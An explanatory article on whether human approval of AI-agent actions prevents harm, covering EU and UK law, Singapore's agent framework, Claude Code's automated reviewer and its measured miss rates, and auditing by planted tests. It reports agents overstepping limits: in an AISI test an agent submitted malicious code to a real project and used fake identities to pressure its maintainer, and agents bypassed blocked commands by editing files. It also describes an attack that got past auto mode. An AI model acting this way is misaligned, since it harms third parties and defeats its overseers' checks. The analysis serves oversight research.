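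The Act doesn't settle who compensates the victims. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost private data without proving that the manufacturer was at fault, but they have to show that the product was defective. The manufacturer doesn't owe less because a third party, such as a careless approver, contributed to the harm, though it may owe less if the person claiming was careless. A company that loses a business database can't claim for it under these rules and has to rely on its contracts.

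### When an approval doesn't count

Under data protection law, having an employee click "approve" isn't always enough to make a decision count as human. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects on them. European regulators have said since 2018 that a token gesture isn't enough to avoid this rule, and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

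In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court reasoned that people would lose protection under that view, because the bank might not be able to explain a score that only the agency understood.

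Applied to agents, the judgment suggests that an agent's proposal could count as the decision if approvers nearly always follow it. How strongly they must rely on it is unclear, and a high approval rate alone shouldn't be enough, since careful approvers can have one too. The GDPR makes the organisations that control or process the data liable for compensation, and they remain liable even if an employee just clicked "approve". But the rule protects people from decisions about themselves, such as a refused loan, so it doesn't apply to an agent deleting a server.

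The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the United Kingdom's version of Article 22. Since February 2026, UK law has treated a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may now make more such decisions, but they must let people contest them and obtain human intervention.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explains meaningful involvement in its guidance on AI and data protection, which it began to revise after the Act. Reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority to reject the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The second condition is important because it means that routine agreement alone isn't treated as proof of carelessness. The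 guidance doesn't specify how much evidence is enough for a decision made in nine seconds.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has the most specific advice on approval gates, although it is voluntary. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises organisations to require approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Organisations should keep approval requests short, make the risk clear, and ensure approvers have the expertise to judge them. If no approver is reachable, the agent should not act.

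Under the framework, organisations should also divide up responsibility before anything goes wrong. In one of its examples, the consultancy PwC Singapore uses agents to draft parts of internal reports. The project owner is responsible for ensuring proper human oversight, the team that built the system is responsible for its guardrails, and users check the drafts. That arrangement would make it harder to blame a user for a missing guardrail. The framework is less clear about failures at the approval step. It holds both the deploying organisation and the people who oversee the agents accountable, but doesn't specify how to divide the blame when the organisation gave those people too little time.

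IMDA also recommends auditing the approvers. A low refusal rate or very short response times may mean that people are rubber-stamping. These are reasonable warning signs, but neither measures how much harm gets through, and an approver who knows that managers are watching the refusal rate can raise it by refusing a few harmless requests. IMDA also suggests looking for "outlier" humans whose decisions differ a lot from everyone else's, but in a team where almost everyone approves without reading, this check would flag the person who reads.

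## When human approval still protects and what can replace it

Human approval is most likely to prevent harm when the approver gets few requests and each concerns a high-stakes action. The approver also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, enough expertise to judge it, and the freedom to refuse. The plane ticket to Japan in the first section would have met all five conditions. The user would have had one request to judge, for an expensive, nonrefundable purchase, and already knew that they had asked for cake ingredients.

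Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could give the operations agent's engineer much more time for each request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that a model classified almost a million actions by customers' agents and judged 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied to the operations agent, the engineer would get 400 requests a year instead of 50,000. That is fewer than two a day, so the engineer's half hour would allow nearly 19 minutes for each.

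A short queue also gives the engineer a better reason to read the requests. Suppose half of the year's 50 harmful actions are irreversible, so that 25 of the 400 requests are harmful. If a miss is still 50 times as bad for the engineer as a false refusal, approving all 400 would be as bad as 1,250 false refusals, while refusing all 400 would produce only 375, so approving everything unread is no longer the better default. Catching just 7 of the 25 would stop as many harmful actions as catching 13.6% of the 50 in the full queue. The 25 reversible harmful actions would need some other safeguard.

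The 0.8% is a model's estimate for agents of all kinds, and an agent that manages live servers probably takes irreversible actions more often.

### A refusal that worked

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran agents on a simulated hacking challenge. It gave them open internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project, then used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

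SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the maintainer had help from Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who had warned that the code was malicious. Two accounts publicly disputed the warning. Demir, who didn't know that the agent controlled both, began to doubt himself. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's model Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious.

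All five conditions seem to have been met. There was one proposed change to examine, and it could have infected the project's users. Demir's test gave him evidence that didn't depend on the agent's account, and he had the skill to interpret it. The maintainer had little to lose by rejecting a stranger's contribution. The independent evidence probably mattered most, because the agent's arguments had already made someone doubt a correct judgment.

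But the project was lucky to get that evidence, since Demir had no duty to look. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. A single refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would catch such a change.

### Limits, undo and bans

Limiting what an agent can access provides protection even if nobody reviews its actions. An agent without access to the customer database can't delete it, whatever command it runs. Willison (2026) wrote that he wanted to work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, because the newest models are so good at finding ways through firewalls.

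Isolation makes an agent less useful. The operations agent has to reach live servers because its job is to change them. Anthropic describes isolation as safe but laborious, because someone must configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. In the UK test, the trouble came through the internet connection, which AISI had opened so that agents could download tools. No agent tried to break out of its isolated environment.

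Making actions reversible reduces the harm from a wrong approval. Wu, Chen and colleagues also tried their system, which undoes a command if the reviewing model objects to its effects, on 682 tasks in which an ordinary-looking job could leak a password, delete data or weaken a security control. With their system, 6.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six other systems. But restoring a workspace can't recall a sent email, so the researchers cut off outgoing network access, which many real jobs need. Undoing an action that has already taken effect also requires someone to notice the damage while a good copy still exists.

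Designers can ban a few actions in advance. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of interviews with Anthropic's customers, reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro ban recursive deletes, which erase a folder and everything in it. Claude Code's automated reviewer also always blocks sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

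Bans don't require anyone's attention, but they occasionally block legitimate use and cover only the routes their author thought of. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that when the usual command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the underlying files, which a ban on the command would not have prevented.

### Sorting requests by stakes

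Some users still manually approve the actions they worry about most. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each step by hand when an agent works on production systems, according to Vorwerck, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let the automated reviewer approve messages to other people. Before the automated reviewer existed, an engineer at Nuro built a tool in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. For the operations agent, the same split would leave 20 proposals a day, as many as its engineer can review carefully in half an hour. Anthropic picked these customers for a promotional article, so their examples show that some people sort requests this way, but not that doing so prevents harm.

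Sorting fails when the designer or the model rates a high-stakes action as low-stakes, because nobody then reviews it. Reversibility is also an imperfect guide to the stakes. An engineer can switch a security alarm back on in a second, but that won't recover what a thief took while it was off.

The agent can do some of the sorting by asking when it is unsure. In the February 2026 usage study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps only if the agent recognises its own uncertainty, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

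### Watching and interrupting

Approval can also give way to supervision, where the agent works without asking and the person steps in when something looks wrong. Experienced users of Claude Code tend to move in this direction. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

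Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to active monitoring. That is plausible, but an interruption rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show whether people stop the harmful actions. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) or because it was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Danger was not among the five most common reasons. Users who approve fewer actions beforehand also have more to correct afterwards.

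Speed is the other problem. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a deletion can take less than one. Someone watching may stop an agent that has been off course for ten minutes, or stop it from wiping a second server after it has wiped the first. The longest turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. In the UK test, the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July and continued until 28 July, when general security monitoring first raised the alarm. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. It now plans to add monitoring that can block an action as it happens, which is closer to a gate.

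Anthropic concludes from the study that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in fewer interruptions, but the low catch rates in the experiments support its doubt about universal approval. The study doesn't show that watching agents works better than approving each action.

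### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer keeps the gate but replaces the person. The one in Claude Code is now the starting arrangement on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic describes how it handles an action:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions that the user's narrower standing permissions cover.
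2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them later.
3. Everything else goes to a separate model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision. It doesn't receive the results of earlier commands either, because attackers can hide instructions there.
4. The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block, it considers the same material again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look cut this to 0.4%.
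5. If the action is still blocked, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the person. If the agent is running with no screen on which to ask, the run ends.

Anthropic has since given the model extra facts, such as whether an upload's destination is public. At Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next.

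The return to manual approval meets some of the conditions for useful approval, since the person gets a rare request that something has already marked as suspicious. But it can't help with a harmful action that the reviewer allows, because nobody gets asked. Retries make this more likely. If an agent tried three versions of the same harmful action and each had an independent 11% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed in

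$$1 - 0.89^3 \approx 30\%$$

of cases. Real attempts aren't independent, and a blocked agent usually looks for something safer, so this is only an illustration of why the software should count blocks at all.

### Why test results range from 6% to 81% missed

In Anthropic's own tests, the reviewer missed about 6% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data and about 17% of 52 real, dangerous actions that went further than the user wanted. Because the second sample is so small, the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but read too much permission into something the user had said. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

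The reviewer blocked 89% of attacks and missed 11% in the experiment with paid testers, which falls within this range. So does its result in a later test, in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set that Anthropic never had access to, so the improvement wasn't limited to examples Anthropic had studied. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't describe ordinary use.

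Ji and colleagues got a very different result in April 2026. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks with a clear goal but deliberately vague limits, such as cleaning up old files without saying exactly which ones. The version of the reviewer they tested missed 81% of the risky actions, partly because 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which never reached the reviewing model. Of the actions that reached it, the model missed 70.3% of the risky ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different.

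In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a later version of Claude Code's reviewer still allowed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) on the same tasks. It also blocked 37% of permitted actions, so it barely distinguished the two. The reviewers in OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code allowed 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively.

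Most of these errors occur because a fact is missing. In one task, the user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Some of the files belong to a colleague, and the benchmark counts deleting those as out of scope, but the request doesn't specify whose files the agent may delete. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. It is debatable whether a reviewer that allows such an action has made a mistake, but the colleague still loses the files.

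Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the limits, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions missed | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The 67% for Claude Code differs from the earlier 54% because the reviewer doesn't always give the same answer. On the same 24 actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 in three attempts. Stating the limits didn't remove every error either. In one run, Codex's reviewer approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, nearly always because it expected the damage to be small or reversible.

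Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks this way, none proposed an out-of-scope action. But Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, and a user who forgot to mention a colleague's files the first time might forget them again.

### Willison's objections

Willison accepted that the reviewer was better than constant prompts, but he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic had commissioned a test in which Trajectory Labs tried 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. However, an average of only 0.09% succeeded with no reviewer and no prompts, so the test is mostly evidence about the models rather than the reviewer.

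Later in August, Willison (2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, which Rehberger says got past auto mode 80% of the time. It manipulated the files around the agent without needing the agent to follow hidden instructions, which may be why the earlier test hadn't revealed the weakness. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to shut it down, but the reviewer blocked that command. Rehberger recommends isolation, restricted network access and keeping passwords away from the agent, and Willison agrees.

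### What a person adds to the reviewer

If the reviewer and a person both have to approve an action, the person helps only by refusing something that the reviewer would allow. Anthropic reports enough about its experiment to work out how often this happened:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
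| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The reviewer alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

For the operations agent, the reviewer alone would let through 5.5 of the 50 harmful actions in a year, and adding the engineer would reduce this to 5.2. At half an hour a day, the engineer would spend about 440 hours on review for each extra harmful action stopped.

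The testers added less than they could have because they weren't good at catching what the reviewer missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If they had refused the same share of both, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of 6. Many of the commands that got past the reviewer apparently looked acceptable to people too.

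Let *m*₁ be the share of harmful actions that one check misses, and *m*₂ the share of those misses that the other check also misses. The share that gets past both is

$$m_1 \times m_2 = 0.110 \times 0.948 \approx 0.104$$

Two checks that each miss 11% would together miss 1.2% if their errors were independent, but still 11% if they made the same errors. A second check therefore has to be good at catching the cases the first misses, which a high average catch rate doesn't guarantee.

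Giving reviewers different information is the most dependable way to keep them from making the same errors. In Claude Code, a separate scanner checks the results of the agent's commands for hidden instructions, and the reviewing model never sees those results. An attack hidden there has to get past the scanner and then lead the agent to a command that looks acceptable to the reviewing model, which the attack can't address directly. But adding Codex's reviewer to Claude Code's would do little to protect the colleague's files, because neither reviewer would know about the limit.

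A second check can be weaker when the person doing it relies on the first, as the breast-screening readers did with their AI prompts. An engineer who knows that the reviewer has already allowed a command may look less closely at it.

Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own projects, so they knew little that the reviewer didn't. A real user knows whose files the agent may delete. Evidence from Yang and colleagues suggests that this knowledge helps most when the user states it at the start, before the agent has chosen a command.

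### Testing a gate with planted proposals

A company can test how well its approval step works by planting harmful proposals, each paired with a similar but harmless one. The software discards the planted harmful proposals even if the approver accepts them.

A perfect score on a few tests proves less than it seems to. If the approver's true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

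$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Planted tests, none missed | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

With one miss in 30, the limit rises to about 15%. At one test a week, the engineer would need about seven months for 30 tests and nearly six years for 300. An automated reviewer can take hundreds at once, though repeating a test adds less evidence than running a new one. If ten tries at one attack reveal little more than a single try, Trajectory Labs' result rules out a success rate above about 4%, compared with 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent. The limits also apply only to the kinds of harm the designer planted.

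An engineer who expects a planted test every week will probably read more carefully, since adding targets with feedback helped people find the real ones in the visual search experiments described earlier. The catch rate measured during testing may therefore fall when the tests stop, so unannounced tests throughout the year are more informative than one audit week.

Approvers may also learn to spot the tests. If every planted command deletes a database with an unfamiliar name, the engineer can catch all of them and still miss a real leak. Tests based on the agent's own past mistakes would be harder to recognise. Penalties for missed tests also make refusing anything unusual the safest choice for the approver. An engineer who refused 5% of harmless proposals for this reason would block about 2,500 a year.

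The most dangerous side effect is that an engineer can mistake a real attack for a test. The engineer may then refuse the strange command and tell nobody, while the agent tries something else. The software can prevent this by revealing right after each answer whether the proposal was planted, and by treating every refusal of a dangerous command that wasn't planted as an incident to investigate.
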